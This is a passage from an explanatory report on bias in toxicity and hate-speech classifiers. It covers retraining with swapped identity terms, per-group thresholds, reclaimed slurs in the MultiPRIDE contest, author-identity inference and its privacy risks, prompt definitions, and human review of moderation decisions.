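This helps explain why Garg and colleagues' classifier missed 83 toxic comments after training with the strongest penalty. It caught only 20 that the baseline had missed. The classifier had come to treat identity terms almost as synonyms. The average similarity between its internal representations of these words was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the baseline, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

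The researchers tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the average difference between swapped versions of toxic comments still fell from 0.24 to 0.03. This happened because the classifier uses the same representation of "gay" in harmless and toxic comments.

Weighting can have the same side effect. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used a similar method to train DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on Civil Comments. The probability that a toxic comment mentioning no group outscored a harmless comment about gay people (the BPSN AUC) rose from 0.80 to 0.92. But the probability that a toxic comment about women outscored a harmless comment mentioning no group fell from 0.95 to 0.85.

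The retraining also made some false alarms worse. Most harmless comments about gay people got lower scores than before, but 4.3% of them now scored above 0.99, compared with none after ordinary training. Judging by the percentages, this was only four of about 94 comments, so the rate is very uncertain. Similar jumps for harmless comments about white people and Muslims suggest the effect is real. A platform that automatically deletes posts with very high scores would remove such comments.

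### Edited examples that teach the wrong lesson

Researchers sometimes edit a training text just enough to reverse its label, hoping that the classifier will learn what makes the text hateful. They call these edits counterfactual data too, but the swaps that Park and Garg used keep the label the same.

Someone might edit the sexist sentence "Women can't drive" to "Some people can't drive" and label it non-sexist. The two sentences differ mainly in the word "women", so a classifier trained on both can learn that the word itself signals sexism. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on such pairs increases false alarms. The table shows the results for BERT trained with and without edited examples.

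| Task and test set | Harmless texts flagged, without and with edits | Harmful texts missed, without and with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts with gendered words | 16% and 37% | 64% and 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% and 49% | 57% and 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts with identity terms | 36% and 43% | 44% and 24% |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 24% and 8% | 35% and 13% |

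In the first three rows, the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless texts. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text has the same effect, so the edits may have made the classifier stricter without changing much of what it had learned. The sexism data made false alarms especially likely because all of its edited examples were non-sexist.

The last row shows that edits can also reduce both kinds of error. More than half of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words, which probably helped the classifier recognize sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Edits to identity terms generally caused the most false alarms. For hate speech, a mixture of edits caused fewer false alarms without lowering F1.

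### Reclaimed slurs, swearing and dialect

None of these methods solves the problem of reclaimed slurs. A classifier can safely ignore the word "gay" but not a slur, and retraining does not give it information about who wrote a post.

The influence of some slurs can grow. After Kennedy and colleagues applied their penalty, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance. The n-word stayed first, and one slur for gay men rose 35 places, although the plural of another fell.

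In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two general approaches on 86,000 tweets. One trains the classifier alongside a simpler program that receives only suspicious words, so that the classifier learns mainly from what those words cannot explain. The other keeps only a third of the training tweets, for example those that are hardest to classify.

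| Training | Accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged: neutral group names | Slurs and similar terms | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 10% | 86% | 65% |
| Discounting swear words | 90% | 14% | 86% | 44% |
| Discounting all listed words | 90% | 11% | 71% | 45% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 95% | 6% | 86% | 62% |

Discounting swear words removed a third of the false alarms on tweets with swearing, but it reduced accuracy and did not help with group names. Training on the hardest tweets helped with group names but hardly with swearing.

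The false positive rates for slurs are based on very few tweets, since they are consistent with the F1 scores only if 14 of the 553 test tweets with slurs were harmless. The classifier mislabeled 12 of those 14 after ordinary training and 10 with the best method. If harmless uses are as rare in the training data, the classifier has few examples of them to learn from, whichever method developers choose.

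Zhou and colleagues also studied tweets in African American English. A classifier trained in the ordinary way flagged 16.8% of the harmless ones as toxic. Training it to discount dialect lowered this false positive rate only to 16.1%, and training it on the hardest tweets lowered it to 13.7%. Correcting the labels lowered it further, to 12.7%. To do this, the researchers had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, translate tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier found the translation harmless. This changed 954 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

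On tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifier with corrected labels flagged Black authors 1.53 times as often as white authors, down from 1.74. But training on a random third of the original tweets also lowered the ratio, to 1.60, so correcting the labels may account for only part of the improvement. The comparison also assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Zhou and colleagues advise against using their automatic rewriting on real platforms and recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets.

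### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can also reduce bias without retraining the classifier by requiring a higher score before flagging posts about a group whose harmless posts score too high. This works perfectly if the classifier separates toxic from harmless posts within each group but scores one group higher. In the earlier example of eight texts, a threshold of 0.5 for the background texts and 0.8 for those about the group would classify all of them correctly, which no single threshold could.

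The scores of toxic and non-toxic posts usually overlap, however, so a higher threshold also lets more abuse through. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about gay people and 1,000 other posts, with 100 toxic posts in each set.

| Posts and threshold | Harmless posts flagged (of 900) | Toxic posts missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Other posts, 0.7 | 18 | 20 |
| Posts about gay people, 0.7 | 90 | 10 |
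| Posts about gay people, 0.85 | 18 | 30 |

Raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps the platform from removing 72 harmless posts about gay people but leaves 20 more attacks on the site. The false positive rates are now equal, but the platform misses 30% of the toxic posts about gay people and 20% of other toxic posts. Setting a separate threshold for each group can usually equalize either the false positive rates or the false negative rates, but not both.

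Surana tried separate thresholds on real comments, with little success. The gap in error rates grew from 9.3 to 11.2 percentage points for comments about Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for comments about women, but shrank from 5.1 to 4.7 for comments about men. Surana blames harmless comments with extremely high scores, but the classifier gave almost no harmless comments such scores in this test. A more likely reason is that Surana set the thresholds using small samples. The thresholds were also meant to equalize total error, which combines false positives and false negatives, so the test does not show whether separate thresholds could equalize false positive rates.

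The same change in threshold can affect tools differently. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer and Google's service less fair.

Critics can also fairly object to separate thresholds on principle as unequal treatment, since a platform might delete an insult aimed at straight people but keep one with the same score aimed at gay people. Supporters can answer that the scores are already unequal and the platform is correcting a known error, as one would with a scale that reads two pounds too heavy. This answer is convincing only if someone has measured the error on both harmless and toxic posts, because otherwise the higher threshold gives gay people less protection.

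The platform also needs to know which group a post is about. In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024) point out that a post can target several groups at once, and that a program for detecting the targets may be more accurate for some groups than for others. An insult aimed at Muslim women could fall under two thresholds. If users learned that mentioning a group led to more lenient treatment, they could also add its name to abusive posts.

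### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and BERT-type models. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared many of the methods on the same data and included newer language models. No standard method improved every measure. Compared with ordinary training, training BERT with swapped examples reduced the gap in false negative rates between comments about men and about women from 12 points to 7.6, but increased the gap in false positive rates from almost nothing to 2 points.

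Penalties based on explanations did better than the older methods, especially at equalizing false negative rates, and combining the two worked better still. Such a penalty could hide the bias from the explanation method without reducing it, so the researchers checked for this. Explanation methods based on attention (the network's internal weighting of words) became worse at revealing bias after training that penalized attention to identity terms. Other methods, such as hiding a word and measuring the change in score, still worked.

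The researchers changed only the prompts of the newer language models and did not retrain them. Telling Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be fair reduced the false positive gap between comments about men and women from 1.4 to 0.4 points but increased the false negative gap from 3.7 to 5.2. The study covered race, religion, and differences between men and women, but not sexual orientation or transgender people, and it excluded comments with slurs.

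The method in *When to Invoke* (2026) also works without retraining. It looks for sentences whose toxicity scores change when the group mentioned changes, and adjusts the language model's judgments of them. In the paper's five worked examples, which cover Black people, Jews, Muslims and white people, the differences almost disappear, but equal scores can still be wrong.

Language models can make it easier to produce examples with swapped terms. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used them to generate 15,175 posts with replacement terms the model chose freely and 21,562 with terms it chose from a list.

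There appear to be no published tests of retraining large current language models in these ways, so it is unknown whether retraining would make Hy4 and DeepSeek catch the hatred of women that Wang and Song found they missed. Penalizing the models for scoring groups differently might help, since both usually flagged the same sentences when they were about other groups. But the penalty could also lower the other groups' scores instead, and the models would then miss more hatred of those groups too.

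## Giving classifiers context about speakers and rules

Retraining changes how a classifier labels a text, but it can't add facts missing from the text, such as who wrote it or what a forum's members allow one another to say. Developers can supply some of these facts by giving the classifier the author's profile or writing rules into its prompt. In 2026 researchers tested both methods on reclaimed slurs, where these facts matter most.

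### The MultiPRIDE contest

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 19 teams built programs to recognize reclaimed language. The organizers collected 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022, mostly tweets. They searched for slurs and neutral words such as "gay", then looked for posts that also contained a word such as "pride" or "rainbow". Friendly uses of these words in everyday conversation are therefore probably scarce in the data.

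Five native speakers from a pool of 165 judged whether the LGBTQ-related words in each post were used "in a reclaimed way", and the majority decided the label. The organizers tried to balance the groups of annotators by gender and LGBTQ identity.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labeled reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

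Annotators agreed so little on the English posts that five other annotators could easily have given many of them the opposite label. Ferrando and colleagues note that an author's biography can help annotators judge a post, but the English posts came without biographies.

Some published examples have doubtful labels. One English post is labeled reclaimed, but its author says they use an anti-trans slur only when talking about working on cars. The author adds that trans people are "too fabulous" for abbreviations. The post is friendly, but the author refuses to use the word for people and never claims to be trans.

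Visconti and Manzi (2026), in *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE*, point out two similar English posts with opposite labels. One attacks straight people who think a comedian's jokes entitle them to call someone the f-word. In the other, the writer says a stranger's use of the word reminded them that society does not fully accept gay people. Both posts object to other people's abuse, but only the first is labeled reclaimed.

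The label "not reclaimed" covers both hateful and harmless posts, from death wishes to statements that trans people are human beings. A program that recognizes reclaimed posts could help a platform avoid some false alarms, but its contest score does not measure how well it separates harmless posts from hateful ones.

### Why the Italian scores are so high

The organizers ranked the entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 score for reclaimed posts and the F1 score for all other posts. As a baseline, they fine-tuned a BERT-type model for each language. Readers can calculate how many test posts the best entry classified correctly from the published precision and recall.

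| Test | Baseline | Best entry | Reclaimed posts it caught | Other posts it called reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, text only | 0.873 | 0.898 | 110 of 139 | 15 of 586 |
| Spanish, text only | 0.700 | 0.778 | 52 of 88 | 28 of 497 |
| English, text only | 0.576 | 0.642 | 22 of 59 | 45 of 626 |
| Italian, with biographies | 0.898 | 0.902 | 117 of 139 | 22 of 586 |
| Spanish, with biographies | 0.697 | 0.738 | 35 of 88 | 8 of 497 |

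The best English program missed 37 of the 59 reclaimed posts, and two thirds of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were not. Its F1 score for reclaimed posts was 0.35. Its macro F1 of 0.642 is higher because it also includes the score for posts that are not reclaimed, which make up most of the data and are easy to classify. A program that never labeled a post as reclaimed would have a macro F1 of about 0.48.

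The Italian results are much better, mainly because of vocabulary. "Forci" and "forcia", respellings of a slur that the community uses for itself, appeared only in reclaimed test posts, while "trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and only 5 that were. A program can learn these patterns without understanding anything about the author. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, came second in Italian with a simple model that counts words and fragments of words, scoring 0.896 and beating many neural networks.

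Classifiers have no such shortcut in English. The f-word appeared in 48 reclaimed test posts and 422 others, and Visconti and Manzi found that the six most common words in the training posts were the same for both labels. The Italian score is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier would handle a word that both friends and bigots use.

### Did author biographies help?

Biographies mostly did not help, although Ferrando and colleagues expected them to because reclamation depends so much on who is speaking. In 24 comparisons between a run with biographies and the matching run without them, including the organizers' baselines, macro F1 rose in 9 and fell in 15. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15.

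Visconti and Manzi used the same set of models for both Italian tests. When they added the biography to the post, their score fell from 0.89 to 0.82, and the share of reclaimed posts they caught fell from 74% to 54%. Many biographies contain phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't reveal whether the author is gay. Crescenzi and colleagues blame hashtags, quotations and political slogans. Another team's small language model was trained on text without emojis, so it could not use a pride flag emoji as a clue.

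These results show that adding a biography to the text is a poor method, but the author's identity may still be relevant. The Italian training data had only 207 reclaimed posts, very few for learning which of thousands of possible profile details matter. But when Dorn and colleagues told language models outright that an author belonged to the group, the benefit was also limited.

A biography also lacks information that a moderator would want. Crescenzi and colleagues read 20 posts that their program had misclassified. Four could be understood only with the earlier messages in the conversation, and five quoted a slur to criticize or mock the people who use it. Knowing that the author is gay would not be enough to classify either kind of post correctly.

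### A program that guesses who is LGBTQ

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to make better use of biographies by first estimating whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ community. Their system has three steps:

1. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads each training post with its author's biography and answers 1 if the author seems to belong to the community and 0 if not. The prompt tells it to consider writing style and any other factor it finds relevant.
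2. A smaller network learns to predict these answers, which gives it an internal representation of the author, a list of numbers.
3. A second network learns to recognize reclaimed slurs, and the system blends the two networks' representations:

combined = g × text representation + (1 − g) × author representation

The weight g lies between 0 and 1. The system computes it separately for each number in the representations and each post, so it can rely more on the author in some cases and more on the words in others.

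DeepSeek classified about 40% of the posts as written by LGBTQ people. Nobody asked the writers, so the accuracy of these guesses is unknown. The smaller network reproduced DeepSeek's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.

The extra steps did not improve performance. In the team's own tests, their system's macro F1 averaged 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary model given the same text and biography. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the systems statistically equivalent because neither difference was significant, but with only five training runs each, the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance. In the official Italian ranking, their better run scored 0.856, below the organizers' baseline of 0.898.

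The system also classified some openly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay people and lesbians. A moderation system with this flaw would miss such abuse. Tedeschini and Fasulo suspect that the estimate of the author's identity may have outweighed the wording of the posts, but they could not confirm it.

However, the method poses a considerable privacy risk. A platform that used it would process guesses about the sexual orientation or gender identity of everyone who posts, including people who have told nobody. If the platform stored the guesses, a leak or a government demand could expose them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say that they use the labels only to train the network. They add on the project's web page that the system is not meant to identify anyone or expose their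 identity. But the first step asks a language model about the sexual orientation or gender identity of the author of every training post, and another developer could keep the answers.

Even a fairly accurate program would make many wrong guesses. Suppose 5% of a platform's million users are LGBTQ and the program is right about 80% of people in either group. It would correctly identify 40,000 LGBTQ users, miss 10,000 and wrongly label 190,000 others. More than four in five of the people it labeled LGBTQ would not be. It would also tend to miss people who hide their identity for safety, so they would benefit least.

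People who wanted to post abuse could also make false claims about themselves, for example by adding a pride flag to their biography if that made moderation more lenient. The contest could not measure this, because the biographies it used were written when there was nothing to gain by lying.

Even a correct guess about whether an author belongs to a group would not settle what a post means. Visconti and Manzi describe a tweet whose author is proud to be gay but lists several slurs that offend him. Their system classified the tweet as reclaimed use, although he was rejecting the words. Visconti and Manzi had considered modeling authors' group membership but decided against it, because without reliable labels it could add bias. That seems the right decision, since the one system that did so performed no better than its baseline.

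### Writing the rules into the prompt

A platform can give a language model an explanation of reclaimed language instead of guessing who its users are. The best English entry in MultiPRIDE, described in *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), gave a Claude model a definition of reclaimed language, a list of the slurs found in the post, and the three most similar training posts with their labels. The paper calls the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the identifier it lists belongs to the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

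They did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so it is unclear whether the definition or the examples helped. The same design was far more lenient in Spanish, where it labeled 33.5% of posts as reclaimed although only 15% were. It identified 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts but wrongly labeled 116 others as reclaimed.

Developers can partly correct such differences by setting a separate threshold for each language. HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) report in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* that this raised F1 by 2 to 5 points. They used the correct labels to choose the thresholds, so the gain may be smaller on new posts. Their ranked English runs came last.

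The most detailed test of written definitions is Chance and Chang's audit, published in November 2026. They used the 300 posts with three slurs from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and treated its annotators' majority view as the correct answer. They tested four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), four moderation systems (Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and Perspective.

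No system agreed well with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Annotators labeled about 59% of the posts reclaimed. A model that used that label as often as the annotators did and had a kappa of 0.30 would match them on about 66% of posts, compared with 52% by chance. Labeling every post reclaimed would be correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, both with definitions in the prompt.

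WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. A platform that removed whatever it flagged would remove all reclaimed uses of these words. But its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, and the posts were not requests.

A suitable rule does not ensure that a classifier handles reclaimed slurs correctly. Llama Guard 3's hate policy covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Read literally, the policy does not cover friendly uses of a slur among members of the group it targets, but the model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates and usually classified them as hate.

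### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang ran most of the models twice, first with a prompt that only described the task and then with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. They ran Llama Guard and WildGuard only once because those models have fixed policies. With the definitions, F1 for reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Wang and Song's definition of hate speech had similarly mixed effects.

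The definitions may not account for all of the gains. The second prompt also included an instruction, missing from the first, to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had made the same assumption when they labeled the posts. A model that treated a post containing the n-word as an outsider's could therefore have given a sensible answer to the first prompt and still been marked wrong. A third prompt, with the assumption about the author but no definitions, would separate the two effects.

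Chance and Chang ran a simpler test on ShieldGemma, adding a sentence to its policy that said reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its scores fell for derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal (0.13 and 0.15), and for the b-word scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a post would have had much the same effect, including more missed abuse.

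The F1 score also makes this change look better than it is. A classifier that labeled all 300 posts as reclaimed would score 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved result.

The definitions also changed the models' explanations. Without definitions, the explanations mentioned features of the text, such as emojis, or described a use of the b-word as affectionate. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations repeated words from it, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and became more alike across the three slurs. A moderator who reads such an explanation may think the model has applied the rule carefully when it has only repeated the rule's wording.

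Results were even more uneven on a harder task, in which the models had to choose which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself. The definitions raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41%, but WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, worse than chance, because the model used only three of the eight categories.

### How far the audit can be trusted

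The annotators of the 300 posts barely agreed on whether and how a slur was reclaimed. Chance and Chang combined two kinds of reclamation into one label, which may have made the labels somewhat more stable. But no model can reliably match a majority vote that might change with different annotators. The models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and the annotators' agreement followed the same order. Chance and Chang see the poor results for the n-word as a burden on Black users. This may be right, but unreliable labels could produce the same pattern.

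Comparisons between the systems are also uncertain, because several of them did not classify slurs as reclaimed or not. Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" from Llama Guard and "harmful" from WildGuard as "derogatory", although a model might flag a post for another reason. They also report written answers from Omni-Moderation, a service that normally returns only scores, but do not fully explain how they obtained those answers.

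The language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all date from 2024, and newer models may follow definitions better. The audit also used only one set of definitions and only English posts. Its results are a good reason to test a written policy before relying on it, but they don't show that written policies can't work.

### Letting each community set its rules

Chance and Chang recommend that platforms automate only decisions that do not depend on who is speaking, send the others to human reviewers, and let communities help write the policy. They did not test these proposals.

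The case for community-set rules is that the place where someone posts is often informative, and using it requires no guess about any individual. Dorn and colleagues' figures for reclaimed slurs (15.5% of texts harmful from in-group authors, 82.4% from outsiders) give a rough idea of the possible benefit. Suppose in-group members write 90% of such posts on a lesbian forum and 10% on a general news site:

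| Rule | Wrong decisions on the forum | Wrong decisions on the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every such post up | 22% | 76% |
| Remove every such post | 78% | 24% |

If the forum and the news site have equal numbers of these posts, a single rule for both sites, whether to leave the posts up or remove them, is wrong about half the time. Leaving them up on the forum and removing them from the news site cuts the error rate to about 23%, and this benefit does not depend on identifying anyone. However, the shares of in-group authors are invented, and real posts differ from the study's templates.

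Letting communities set their own rules depends on each having a separate space. On a public feed, friends and strangers see the same post, and no single community can set the rule. Members also disagree, as the annotators of the 300 posts did, so a few moderators may write rules that many members dislike. A hostile forum could permit abuse of outsiders, so the platform would still need minimum standards for everyone.

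A community that wants a language model to enforce its rules may do better to give it past decisions as well as definitions. In Dorn and colleagues' study, worked examples helped more than information about a post's author, and the best English entry in MultiPRIDE also used worked examples. But the examples have to match the task. When Crescenzi and colleagues added similar posts from an older Italian dataset of homophobic and transphobic speech, their score fell from 0.896 to 0.831. The search for similar posts tended to match posts defending trans people with attacks on them, because both used the same words.

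### Human review and appeals

Plans for human review usually have the classifier decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Visconti and Manzi's English system instead had a larger language model, Llama 4 Scout, check the first classifier's answer whenever that classifier was less than 90% confident. The system came second in English, but it caught only 21 of the 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 46 others as reclaimed. Llama 4 Scout alone had performed worse in the team's own tests.

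Human reviewers could look at the earlier conversation, which the larger model did not see. They would reduce errors only if they judged the posts they receive more accurately than the classifier does. Suppose a classifier misjudges 200 of 1,000 posts with slurs. It sends reviewers the 300 posts it is least sure about, which include 120 of its mistakes, and the other 80 mistakes remain. If reviewers are wrong about 20% of the posts they see, they leave 60 errors, and the total falls from 200 to 140. If they are wrong about 40%, they leave 120 errors and the total is still 200, so the review costs money without reducing errors.

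The second case is a real possibility for reclaimed slurs, since even annotators from the affected communities often disagreed about which posts to report. Having several people read each post would help if their mistakes were independent. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three would then be right 78% of the time, but this takes three times as much reviewing. Sending reviewers only the uncertain posts also leaves the classifier's confident mistakes uncorrected. Chance and Chang's proposal to choose posts by subject would catch more of these mistakes, but people would have to read every post with a reclaimed slur.

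Appeals let the author, who knows most about the post, explain a joke, provide the rest of a conversation or say that they belong to the group. The platform learns about group membership only from people who choose to disclose it, which is much less intrusive than estimating everyone's identity in advance. Appeals still put pressure on some people to come out to a company to recover a post, and some people will lie. An appeal also comes after the removal, so a restored joke may have lost its audience, and authors who don't expect to succeed may not bother appealing.

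Neither the contest nor the audit measured how often human review or appeals correct mistaken decisions about reclaimed slurs. A platform could measure this by having community members judge a random sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed, and comparing their judgments with the decisions of the classifier, the reviewers and the appeals staff.
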